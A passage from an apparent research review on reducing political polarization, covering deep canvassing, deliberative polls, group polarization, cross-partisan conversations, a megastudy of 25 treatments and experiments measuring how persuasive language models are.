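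A much larger study points the other way. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and one told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. A model told to use deep canvassing was less persuasive than one given the basic prompt.

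The two results may be compatible. Most political issues are not about accepting a group of people, so a story about one person may have little bearing on them. A language model can also produce far more facts than a canvasser with five minutes of talking points. One model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when researchers told it to use information. The immigration experiment therefore doesn't show that stories always persuade better than arguments. Persuasiveness is also not a sign of accuracy, because the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

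In written conversations, AI also moved attitudes 5.9 percentage points further than professional canvassers did, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

### Do the canvassers change too?

Canvassers who ask people for their stories spend days listening to opponents. For *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists*, Kalla and Broockman (2022) surveyed 150 canvassers before their training and after their campaign. Two of the three campaigns were about immigration, and the third tried to persuade Republican-leaning voters to choose Joe Biden over Donald Trump in 2020. The canvassers were mostly very liberal, and voters told them a story in 74 percent of conversations.

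The canvassers rated Trump's voters an average of 17.9 out of 100 on the feeling thermometer before the campaigns, and 4.5 points higher afterwards. Their ratings of Republican voters rose by 3.8 points from 30.6. Their ratings of their own side hardly changed, so the gap narrowed because they felt warmer toward opponents. They didn't become noticeably warmer toward Republican politicians, whom they had not met.

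The researchers also asked the Biden campaign's canvassers what had surprised them most. About a quarter of the answers were about a connection that made opponents seem more human, and 12 percent were about realising that opponents were not all alike. About 7 percent were negative, and one bad conversation can confirm a stereotype even in a programme that works on average.

There was no control group, so the improvement could have had another cause. Regression to the mean is unlikely, since the canvassers were not chosen for their low ratings. Outside events also seem unlikely to have made liberals warmer toward Trump's voters during three separate campaigns, one just before an election. Canvassers who had more conversations changed more, which suggests the conversations mattered, although people who enjoyed talking to opponents may also have made more calls. In the immigration campaigns,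 the final survey came a median of 15 days after a canvasser's last conversation, so it is unclear how long the warmth lasted.

The researchers measured different outcomes for voters and canvassers. They asked voters about immigrants or the election but not about their feelings toward the other party. They reported canvassers' feelings toward opponents but not whether canvassers had changed their minds about immigration. It would be useful to know whether hearing many voters worry about wages or crime changed canvassers' own views at all, or at least helped them explain the voters' reasons better.

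### Only one person is supposed to change their mind

Deep canvassing is persuasion, even though it looks like an open conversation. The canvasser starts with a view they want the voter to adopt. They ask whether the voter has changed their mind, but the script gives the voter no chance to ask them the same question. When it works, the two disagree less because the voter has moved toward the canvasser's view.

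Canvassers can also use stories for any cause. One who wanted less immigration could tell the story of a worker who lost a job to someone paid illegally low wages, and nothing in the theory implies that this would be less persuasive. Kalla and Broockman note that nobody knows what would happen if both sides of a campaign used the method. They think the effects on policy views might cancel out, but people might still become more tolerant of those who disagree.

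The experiments were mostly about prejudice, where a story is relevant evidence. Someone who believes that all transgender people are dangerous learns something from hearing about one who isn't. But a single story is weak evidence of how often something happens or how likely it is. In the earlier dam example, a resident's account of the last flood might make both engineers care more about safety, but it would not help them estimate how likely the dam is to fail.

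## Does balanced group discussion bring people together?

Unlike deep canvassers, who want the voter to adopt a particular view, the organisers of a deliberative poll try not to favour any answer. They bring together a random sample of the public, present arguments on both sides of an issue and ask each person's opinion after they have discussed it. In a well-known American example, Democrats and Republicans moved closer on most of the issues that divided them and became much warmer toward each other. But in other experiments discussion has made people more extreme, so the effect depends heavily on who takes part and what they are asked to do.

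### How a deliberative poll works

The organisers first survey a random sample, as in an ordinary opinion poll. Participants then get a briefing with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. A committee whose members hold differing views has already checked the briefing for balance and accuracy.

Next, the organisers randomly divide participants into small groups, each with a moderator. Moderators try to cover the arguments on both sides without revealing their own views. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and everyone meets to hear the answers. At the end, participants privately answer the original survey again. Where possible, a control group answers the survey both times without getting the briefing or joining the discussions.

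Participants never have to agree on anything or vote, whereas in a citizens' jury, up to about two dozen people try to reach a joint recommendation.

In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) explain why this might bring opponents closer. Voters normally have little reason to study an issue, because one vote among millions is unlikely to matter. In a small group, each person's opinion counts for more, and they may have to justify it. The psychologist Ziva Kunda concluded that people in such situations try harder to be accurate. Participants who have mostly heard their own side's arguments should move toward the other side once they take its case seriously. Feelings toward the other side should improve too, because participants meet as equals and work together on the questions for the experts.

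### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas at an event called America in One Room. The survey organisation NORC had recruited them, along with a control group of 844, from a nationally representative panel. Participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in the same groups of about 13 all weekend. Before and after the event, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

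Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each of these, at least 15 percent of each party had given the most extreme answer, with the two parties at opposite ends of the scale, and most party members who took a position were on the same side as those at their party's extreme.

By the end of the weekend, the two parties' average ratings had moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. The researchers count 19 of these changes as statistically significant, including one where the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour. When compared with changes in the control group, 20 were significant. The table shows rounded average ratings for five of the proposals before and after the weekend.

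| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Require Congress to approve sending troops into combat | 8.7 → 8.5 | 4.1 → 5.4 | 4.6 → 3.1 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

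The parties' averages moved in the same direction on 19 of the 26 proposals (sometimes by very little), toward each other on six and apart on one. Most of the change therefore came from both parties moving the same way, with one moving further and closing part of the gap. The average gap across all 26 proposals fell from 3.9 points to 3.0, so about three quarters of the disagreement remained.

Some of the narrowing may be due to the scale. Before the event, Democrats rated a programme that protects immigrants who came to the country illegally as children 8.7 on average. They had little room to rise, and reached 9.3 afterwards. Republicans rose from 4.6 to 6.1. The gap tends to shrink when a persuasive case moves both parties toward an end of the scale that one of them has nearly reached.

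People who had started at 0 or 10 moved toward the centre, on average, on all 26 proposals, but they could not have moved in any other direction. The comparison with the control group is better evidence, and it also showed a significant change on every proposal.

Feelings changed more than positions. Democrats' average rating of Republicans on the feeling thermometer rose from 19.5 to 32.6, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20.2 to 34.6. Ratings in the control group hardly moved. Participants' ratings of their own party also changed little, so affective polarization fell mainly because they felt warmer toward the other side. Compared with the control group, it fell by 10 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Both drops are much larger than the average effect in *Why Depolarization is Hard*, but few of the treatments in that meta-analysis probably lasted a whole weekend.

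The people with the most extreme positions warmed the most toward the other party. Among the 38 Democrats who had given extreme answers to at least 16 of the 26 questions, the average rating of Republicans rose from 8 to 24. Among the 10 such Republicans, the average rating of Democrats rose from 5 to 29. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that these people may have had the least serious contact with the other side. Regression to the mean could also explain some of the pattern, since ratings that start near zero can hardly fall.

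### Who came, and what lasted

The people who came to Dallas had agreed to spend a long weekend talking politics with strangers, while the control group only had to answer questionnaires. Comparing the two groups resembles the mistake in EGAP's example of comparing the 80 people who took a treatment with everyone who went untreated. People willing to attend may be unusually curious or unusually ready to change their minds. Deliberative polls tend to attract too few young people, people with little education and people who don't care about the topic.

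Organisers try to reduce this problem by recruiting persistently, paying participants and covering their travel. Fishkin and colleagues also compared how much each group changed, not just where it ended up. An initial difference between the groups can't by itself explain why only one changed. But the people who came may still have been easier to influence, so the results may not apply to people who would have refused to go.

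All but three of the 526 participants stayed for the whole weekend, so attrition was not a problem during the event. It is more of a concern in the surveys over the following year, which Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* They combined each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Ten months after the event, participants had moved much of the way back toward their original positions. Some differences remained, but they seem to disappear when participants are compared with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues report that the average scores are nearly the same whether or not they include people who missed a survey.

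They argue that the reversal matters little if the purpose is to consult the public. A government that wants to know what informed citizens would recommend can use the answers participants give at the end of the weekend, even if they later go back to their usual news and friends. But it is a serious disappointment for anyone hoping to reduce polarization. Deep canvassing changed attitudes much less, but more of that change lasted for several months.

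Participants and the control group did differ a year later in which presidential candidate they preferred. Shortly before the 2020 election, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think that the weekend made participants more engaged in politics, and that this affected how they voted even after their policy views had moved back. But these figures compare the two groups at only one point in time, so some of the gap could come from differences in who came to Dallas or who kept answering surveys. Even a large shift toward one candidate wouldn't show that participants had become less polarized.

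The briefings or experts might also have favoured one side. On average, participants became more liberal on four of the five subjects but more conservative on the economy, which had one of the largest shifts. Democrats' support for the savings bond, which one of their party's presidential candidates had proposed, fell from 62 to 21 percent. The event didn't push everyone toward the same party's platform, but we can't tell from the opinion shifts alone whether the materials on a particular subject were fair.

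### When like-minded people talk

In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) was much less hopeful about discussion. He argued that deliberation tends to push groups further in the direction they already lean. People who oppose the minimum wage, for example, are likely to oppose it more strongly after talking to each other.

One cause is that people hear more arguments for one side than the other. Suppose six neighbours all lean toward banning wood stoves. Each knows three arguments for a ban and one against, but not all the same ones. After an evening's discussion, everyone has heard six arguments for the ban and two against, so the ban's lead has grown from two arguments to four. They may reasonably feel surer, even though nobody pressured them. If half the group had been opponents with the reverse mix of arguments, everyone might have heard the same number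 on each side.

The other cause is social comparison. People notice where their friends and allies stand and adjust their own positions to fit in. In a group that leans one way, people with doubts may keep quiet, which makes the group look more united than it is.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie tested this with 63 people in Colorado (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007). Residents of Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, met in separate groups to discuss same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and climate change. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. In the working-paper version, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie also report that the gap between the two cities grew significantly, while differences of opinion within each group shrank.

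So a discussion can create agreement among the people in the room while increasing disagreement in society. Someone who watched only one of the Boulder groups might have thought the meeting had brought people together.

The experiment involved few people, all from two cities known for their politics, and nobody was in a mixed group. It shows what can happen when like-minded people talk, but not that discussion in general makes people more extreme. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 80 papers on deliberation and polarization. About half the papers reported that polarization increased, and half that it decreased.

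### Do deliberative polls have the same problem?

A broader test uses records from 21 deliberative polls in Europe, the United States, China and Australia, in which 5,736 people in 372 small groups discussed subjects from crime to health care. Attitudes are scored from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. A group whose average rises from 0.60 to 0.65 has polarized by 0.05, while one whose average falls from 0.60 to 0.55 has moderated by the same amount.

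On average, groups' views became more moderate by 0.022. In a group of 20, that is equivalent to slightly fewer than five people each moving 0.1 toward the other side. Groups polarized in about 45 percent of cases, where each case is one group's view on one issue. They became more uniform in about 60 percent of cases, but the typical change was also very small. They usually did not move toward the initial views of their male, richer or better-educated members.

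Participants did change their minds. Their attitudes moved by an average of 0.2, a fifth of the whole scale, but many of these movements cancelled out. Some of the slight moderation may be regression to the mean. Even so, there is no sign of the consistent movement toward extremes that Sunstein described.

Deliberative polls differ from the Colorado discussions in several ways that could explain this. Random assignment puts people with different views in the same group. The briefing and the moderator supply arguments the group might not have raised on its own. Participants don't vote by a show of hands, and they give their final opinions privately, so they have less reason to follow the majority. In Dallas, more than 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

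### Which ingredient matters?

These features all occur together, so comparing Dallas with Colorado can't show which matters most. A few studies have tried to separate their effects.

The briefing alone seems to do little. Fishkin and colleagues cite two studies, one by Farrar and colleagues and one by Sandefur and colleagues, that looked at parts of a deliberative poll separately. People who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all.

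The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers* describes a poll of more than 700 Californians that had two control groups, only one of which watched the video briefing. Comparing the two control groups shows the effect of the video. Comparing the participants with the control group that watched it shows what the discussions and expert panels added, but the design does not separate the effect of the discussions from that of the experts.

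At a series of town hall meetings on American fiscal policy, organisers randomly assigned people to tables, so researchers could measure how each person's views depended on their tablemates. Random assignment makes this a more direct test of group composition than a comparison between two cities. The results did not fit the law of group polarization.

Researchers have also replaced human moderators with an automated system. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, describes an online deliberative poll on climate change with nearly 1,000 participants in 104 groups and a control group of nearly 700. The system gives each speaker up to 45 seconds, encourages quiet people to speak and intervenes when someone is uncivil. Participants have rated it at least as highly as participants in other projects rated their human moderators. A fair test of what moderators contribute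 would randomly assign groups to a human moderator, an automated one or none.

Goyal and colleagues studied the discussions at an online event with 617 participants from American colleges and universities. They used a language model to rate 6,232 statements on how well they were justified, how new their ideas were and how much they supported a proposal, from 0 (opposition) to 2 (support). In groups where the average statement was one point more supportive, opinion shifted 1.6 points further toward the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference was 1.2 points among people who had not spoken about that proposal, so people don't seem to need to argue for a proposal aloud to move toward it.

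The link was stronger when speakers justified their views better, but not when they introduced more new ideas. Justifying a view here meant only supporting it with examples or anecdotes. Stories also seemed to matter in deep canvassing. But the event had no control group, and the researchers did not vary what people said. Some participants may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then expressed their new opinions in the discussion.

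### When people change places

Most measures of polarization capture how spread out opinions are but not who holds them, so even a careful measure can miss much of what happens in a discussion. In this invented example, four people rate a proposal from 0 to 10 before a discussion, which then has one of two outcomes.

| | Before | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Bo | 3 | 4 | 6 |
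| Cy | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Di | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Variance (spread) | 13.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Kendall's τ | – | 1.00 | 0.33 |

A polarization score based on variance is the same for both outcomes, because the final ratings are 3, 4, 6 and 7 in each. In the first, everyone has moved halfway to the average and nobody has changed sides. In the second, Bo has become a supporter and Cy an opponent.

Goyal and colleagues propose using Kendall's τ to tell these outcomes apart. For each pair of people, they check whether the one who was more favourable before the discussion is still more favourable afterwards. Then

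τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs.

Four people make six pairs. In the second outcome, four pairs keep their order and two reverse it, so τ is (4 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.33. If everyone moved by the same amount, τ would be 1. A lower τ means more people have changed places, which Goyal and colleagues call opinion mixing.

They applied this to two online deliberative polls organised with Meta. The 2022 poll covered 32 countries, with 6,342 participants and a randomly assigned control group of 6,101 people. Across 71 questions about safety and governance in virtual worlds, the median τ was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group, and τ was lower for participants on 69 of the questions. In the 2023 poll, the median was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group, and τ was lower for participants on 41 of 44 questions.

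The difference is consistent but small. About 65 percent of pairs kept their order in the control group (τ = 0.296), compared with about 62 percent in the deliberation group (τ = 0.248). More than a third of the control group's pairs therefore changed order without any discussion, presumably because many people had no firm opinion or answered a little differently the second time. Deliberation raised that share by only two or three percentage points. The increase may reflect people reconsidering their views, as Goyal and colleagues suggest, but careless changes would affect τ in the same way as well-reasoned ones.

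In 2022, the variance of participants' opinions fell by a median of 4 percent, less than the 6.8 percent drop in the control group. The drop among participants is therefore not evidence that discussion brought them together, since answering the same questions twice was enough to make opinions converge. Results varied more by question among participants, whose opinions became more spread out on 28 of the 71 questions, compared with only two in the control group.

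These figures include only people who gave a numerical rating in both surveys. In 2022, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3 to 3.3 percent among participants and from 9.4 to 7.6 percent in the control group. Discussion seems to help people form opinions. Leaving out those who had none at first could affect the comparison, though Goyal and colleagues assume that it does not.

### Deliberating about AI policy

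In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on regulating AI, which it describes in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed proposals from a Colorado law on AI systems that make or influence decisions about people, for example in workplaces, health care and housing. Topics included consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use these systems.

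The poll was about automated decisions, not generative AI such as chatbots, and participants were not debating whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A typical question under the law was what a company must tell someone before an algorithm helps make an important decision about them. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the law required companies to explain the system's purpose and any right to opt out of profiling, and to explain afterwards how they had reached the decision. Colorado has since replaced the law.

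The Colorado sample had only 52 people, so the margin of error for a simple percentage is about 14 points in either direction, compared with about 7 points for the 202 people in the national sample. Moderate changes of opinion in Colorado would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance.

The 2023 poll with Meta was much larger and did concern generative AI. Stanford's centre for research on democracy, CDDRL, reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should develop and interact with humans. In the analysis by Goyal and colleagues, the spread of opinions narrowed on 40 of the 44 questions. The median narrowing was 9.3 percent among participants and 5.8 percent in the control group, which answered the survey twice without the discussion. Discussion therefore seems to have brought people slightly closer on this subject. But the participants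 were members of the public who had not spent years defending a position on AI, and many may never have thought much about the questions before.

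## Do conversations across a divide change beliefs, or only feelings?

A deliberative poll needs moderators, experts and participants with a free weekend. Most people who want to talk to the other side have none of these, so researchers have also tested conversations of about ten minutes between two strangers from opposed parties. These tend to make people warmer toward the other party for a while, but rarely change their views. Views do change when one partner sets out to persuade the other, especially if that partner is an AI system, but few of these persuasion experiments have measured how people feel about their opponents afterwards.

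### A perfect day with an opponent

Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls of about 12 minutes. In their first experiment, all 478 participants talked about what their perfect day would look like. Just before the call, the researchers told a random group that their partner supported the other party and did not tell the others.

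People who knew their conversation partner supported the other party rated that party's voters 9 degrees warmer afterwards than people who didn't know. They were also more likely to think those voters respected people like them. Since both groups had the same kind of conversation, the 9 degrees is the effect of knowing that the pleasant stranger is an opponent, not the effect of talking.

Although participants felt warmer, they were no more likely to adopt the other party's policy views, support cooperation between the parties or want to discuss politics with opponents. The warmth had disappeared by the time the researchers surveyed them again about three months later.

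The second experiment, with 338 people, added two political topics. Some pairs discussed what they liked about their own party, and others discussed what they disliked about the other party. Discussing a perfect day again made people warmer, by 0.41 standard deviations, but neither political topic had a reliable effect. People who had discussed their own party's strengths felt less listened to.

Conversations in which people criticised the other party went better than one might expect. They lasted longest, with a median of 18 minutes compared with under 14 for the rest, and participants came away more convinced that talking across party lines matters. In the recordings, many people agreed with the criticisms of their own party. Participants' estimated gain in warmth was 0.15 standard deviations, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell whether there was no effect or a modest improvement.

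Santoro and Broockman asked about parties because ordinary Democrats and Republicans often agree on particular issues. The political prompts therefore drew attention to party loyalty as well as to disagreement, and either could have spoiled the mood. So the study doesn't show that people should never discuss what they disagree about.

### What happens when the disagreement is visible

de Jong (2024), in *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, tested conversations about particular issues. The experiment matched 582 Labour and Conservative voters for anonymous ten-minute text chats about immigration or redistribution. Both people could see the other's party and opinion throughout, and nobody moderated. A control group answered the questions about feelings before its chats instead of after them.

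People who had already chatted reported 1.19 points more sympathy for the other party's voters on an 11-point scale than those who had not yet, and their willingness to discuss politics with those voters was higher by the same amount. The gain in sympathy was about 0.3 points smaller for each extra point between the partners' opinions on a five-point scale, and it was no longer detectable when partners were more than about 2.5 points apart.

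Many of the chats contained little argument. In 49 percent of them, the partners expressed only agreement, and in 27 percent they disagreed but looked for common ground. Only 24 percent consisted purely of opposing views. Voters who expect a fight with a typical opponent may simply be relieved to meet someone reasonable.

Opinions moved toward the other party by an average of 0.03 points on the five-point scale, with a margin of error from −0.13 to 0.20. Before the chat, when Conservatives learned that their partner would see their opinion, they gave one 0.37 points more moderate than the one they had given privately a few days earlier. A researcher who had only opinions stated in front of an opponent might have mistaken this shift for persuasion.

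Two to three weeks later, the gain in sympathy had disappeared, but people were still about half a point more willing to discuss politics with opponents. This comparison is weaker because the control group had also had its chats by then, so the researcher had to use that group's earlier answers. Still, a greater willingness to talk could matter more than a brief rise in warmth if it leads to further conversations.

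Starting from common ground may help. In an experiment around Philadelphia, more than 500 people met in person, read a short article about how much Democrats and Republicans agree on, and took turns responding to it before discussing politics. The Fulcrum's *Reducing hostility with cross party conversations* reports that partisan hostility fell by almost 20 percent. Because the experiment combined the article with the discussion, the result doesn't show how much the discussion contributed.

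All these participants had agreed to talk to a stranger. Tripodi's *Bridging the divide* describes an experiment with video discussions of political facts. Partisans preferred like-minded partners because they expected discomfort or distrust from opponents. The people who most dislike the other side are probably also the hardest to persuade to take part.

### Twenty-five treatments at once

Conversation is only one of many methods for improving feelings between parties. In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 25 treatments in one experiment with 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans. They chose the treatments from 252 proposals by academics and practitioners. Most of the treatments asked people to watch, read or answer something on their own.

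Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced animosity, and the average reduction was 5.0 points on a 100-point scale. The treatments also affected behavior. When people had 50 cents to divide with a supporter of the other party, those in the control group gave away 17.6 cents, and the treatments raised this by 2.2 cents on average.

The most effective treatment, at 10.5 points, was a video originally made for a brewery. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes how pairs of strangers in the video build a bar together, then learn from recordings that they strongly disagree about a subject such as climate change or feminism. All of them choose to stay and talk about it over a beer. Watching other people get along may therefore improve feelings as much as a real conversation does, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

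Explaining why opponents think as they do was much less effective. Reading about painful experiences behind an opponent's views reduced animosity by 2.1 points, and imagining what one would believe if born into different circumstances reduced it by 1.8 points.

Beliefs proved harder to change than feelings. Only five treatments made people less sceptical of facts that suit the other party, such as who lawfully won a presidential election. Treatments that reduced animosity more also tended to reduce this scepticism more, but the correlation was 0.45, so differences in one effect account for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

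Changes in feelings were even less closely connected to changes in support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept an election defeat. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.25, whereas academics and practitioners had predicted about 0.5. One text argued that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of conflict. The text reduced animosity by 10.2 points, almost as much as the beer video, but slightly increased support for undemocratic practices.

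### More treatments, repeated treatments

After two weeks, Voelkel and colleagues retested ten of the treatments that had reduced animosity, including the seven strongest. Six still had a detectable effect, and on average about a third of the original improvement remained.

The effects of the 77 treatments in *Why Depolarization is Hard* faded faster than those in the megastudy. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, three quarters of the improvement was gone after a week. At that rate, an initial gain of 5.4 points would have shrunk to about 1.4. The megastudy's effects may have faded more slowly partly because it chose its strongest treatments for the follow-up.

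Combining or repeating treatments did not produce substantially larger or longer-lasting improvements. Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood, who also conducted the meta-analysis, gave some of 3,500 people several treatments in one sitting. In another experiment, with more than 5,000 people, they repeated a treatment as a "booster shot".

If the effects simply added up, two average treatments would have reduced animosity by nearly 11 points. Perhaps most treatments work by reminding people of the same thing, that many opponents are decent, and a second reminder adds little. But the result is about brief treatments, so it may not apply to meeting the same opponent every week and getting to know them.

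Dartmouth reports that Holliday and colleagues consider genuine dialogue the most effective tool available, even though it is difficult to scale. The paired conversations support this only in part. The 9-degree gain in Santoro and Broockman's experiment was larger than the average treatment achieves, but it didn't last either.

### Arguing with a machine

Experiments with language models have instead tried to change beliefs directly, without addressing feelings. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a model argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed, using evidence that addressed each person's own version. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), summarizing this work in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, write that the conversations reduced belief substantially and durably,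 even though a believer can treat evidence against a conspiracy as part of the cover-up.

Perhaps people listened because they saw the machine as neutral, or because it was less embarrassing to admit a mistake to it. Boissin and colleagues tested this with 955 people. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. They then exchanged two rounds of messages with the model GPT-4o, which argued against the belief. The researchers told some people they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert.

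Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points out of 100, and belief in the other claims fell by 5. Neither the label nor a more human tone made a detectable difference. Among participants told they were talking to an expert, 45 percent clearly described a human in their comments and 21 percent suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Everyone in this experiment heard counterarguments, and the researchers kept only people who started out at least 50 percent sure of their belief, so some of the drop could be regression to the mean. This doesn't affect the comparison between the labels, which was the experiment's main purpose.

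"AI" and "expert" are also fairly neutral labels, and a party label may matter more. In a British and American experiment with more than 3,200 people, *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* found that affective polarization and differences in political views were both lower when a counterargument came from someone in the participant's own party than from an opponent or a person with no party. The evidence is borderline after correcting for the number of tests, but it fits the idea that people learn more easily from sources they trust.

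### Debating, discussing and persuading

The participant's task in a conversation also matters. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated a randomly assigned side of a question against either another person or GPT-4. Participants generally ended up closer to the side they argued for, like the competitive debaters who came to believe their assigned case. The exception was when GPT-4 had personal details such as the participant's age, gender, education and politics. It was then more persuasive than a human opponent in 64 percent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive.

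Less combative conversations also change opinions, though not necessarily in a way that brings people together. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared chatbot conversations with deliberative polls on the same questions. It randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six models about either a policy topic or, as a control, travel. The models were not told to persuade. The 65 policy proposals came from four earlier polls and covered subjects such as taxes, energy and chatbot behaviour.

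About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On average, opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, which did not happen in the control group. But while the gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls, it barely changed after the chatbot conversations, growing by 0.03. Opinions also became slightly more spread out, but not clearly more than in the control group.

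People can learn from a conversation roughly what they would have learned from a deliberative poll, without getting any closer to their opponents. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than a political opponent would, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

They did find that people didn't have to enjoy a conversation to be influenced by it. Participants rated GPT-5 lower than other models on most measures, including enjoyment, while DeepSeek's model did well on them. Yet all six models had very similar effects on opinions.

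### How much can a good arguer achieve?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the largest comparison of human and AI persuaders. People in the United Kingdom rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how far opinions moved compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
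|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 16 hours of research, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | | About 10 |
| AI without these limits | | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the policy positions themselves and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50 percent more checkable claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

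Among people who began by opposing the position, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity, so these conversations can affect behaviour as well as survey answers.

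Even the untrained persuaders moved opinion by 4.7 points. This may conflict less than it seems to with the British chats between Labour and Conservative voters, because de Jong's experiment could have missed an effect of that size. On a five-point scale, where the lowest and highest answers are four points apart, 4.7 percent of the range is 0.19 points, and the experiment's margin of error was as large as 0.20. The tasks also differed, since the persuaders were trying to change someone's mind, while de Jong's participants could just chat, and half of them expressed no disagreement.

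AI persuasion also works for opposite causes. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that, in a study of the 2024 American election, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that chatbots in experiments in four countries often moved opposition voters by 10 percentage points or more, in either direction. Whether this narrows a disagreement depends on who talks to which chatbot. It could easily widen the gap if people choose chatbots that share their politics.

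### Why argument can do what exposure doesn't

Followers of an opposing Twitter account saw hundreds of messages in a month, and the feed experiments lasted weeks or months, yet most of these experiments found little change in opinions. Fifteen minutes of argument often changes opinions more. Attention must be part of the reason, because a person who has to reply to an argument can't scroll past it.

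The back-and-forth of conversation also helps. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI conversations with a single AI-written message and found the conversations 41 percent more persuasive with one model and 52 percent more with another. The differences were 2.9 and 3.6 percentage points, which implies that the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points. Reading a direct argument on the question therefore produced roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

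Much of the rest seems to depend on having the right facts at hand. Elite debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory because of a particular photograph needs an explanation of that photograph, and few human opponents would have one ready.

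New information might also explain why changes in belief seem to last longer than warmth. Santoro and Broockman argue that a conversation between two ordinary people rarely gives them new facts to think about, and that both then return to the surroundings that made them hostile. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 percent of the change in opinion remained after a month. New information doesn't always make a change last, though, since the Fox News viewers learned a lot from CNN and still drifted back to their earlier views within two months.

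Most of these experiments measured only people's views on the issue, so it is still unclear whether a persuasive argument leaves them warmer or colder toward those who disagree. No one has shown that two human opponents can match the AI by taking more time. If the AI has an advantage mainly because it can supply more relevant information, opponents who exchange carefully researched written replies over several days might change each other's minds more than they would in a ten-minute conversation.

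## What happens when experts who disagree work together?

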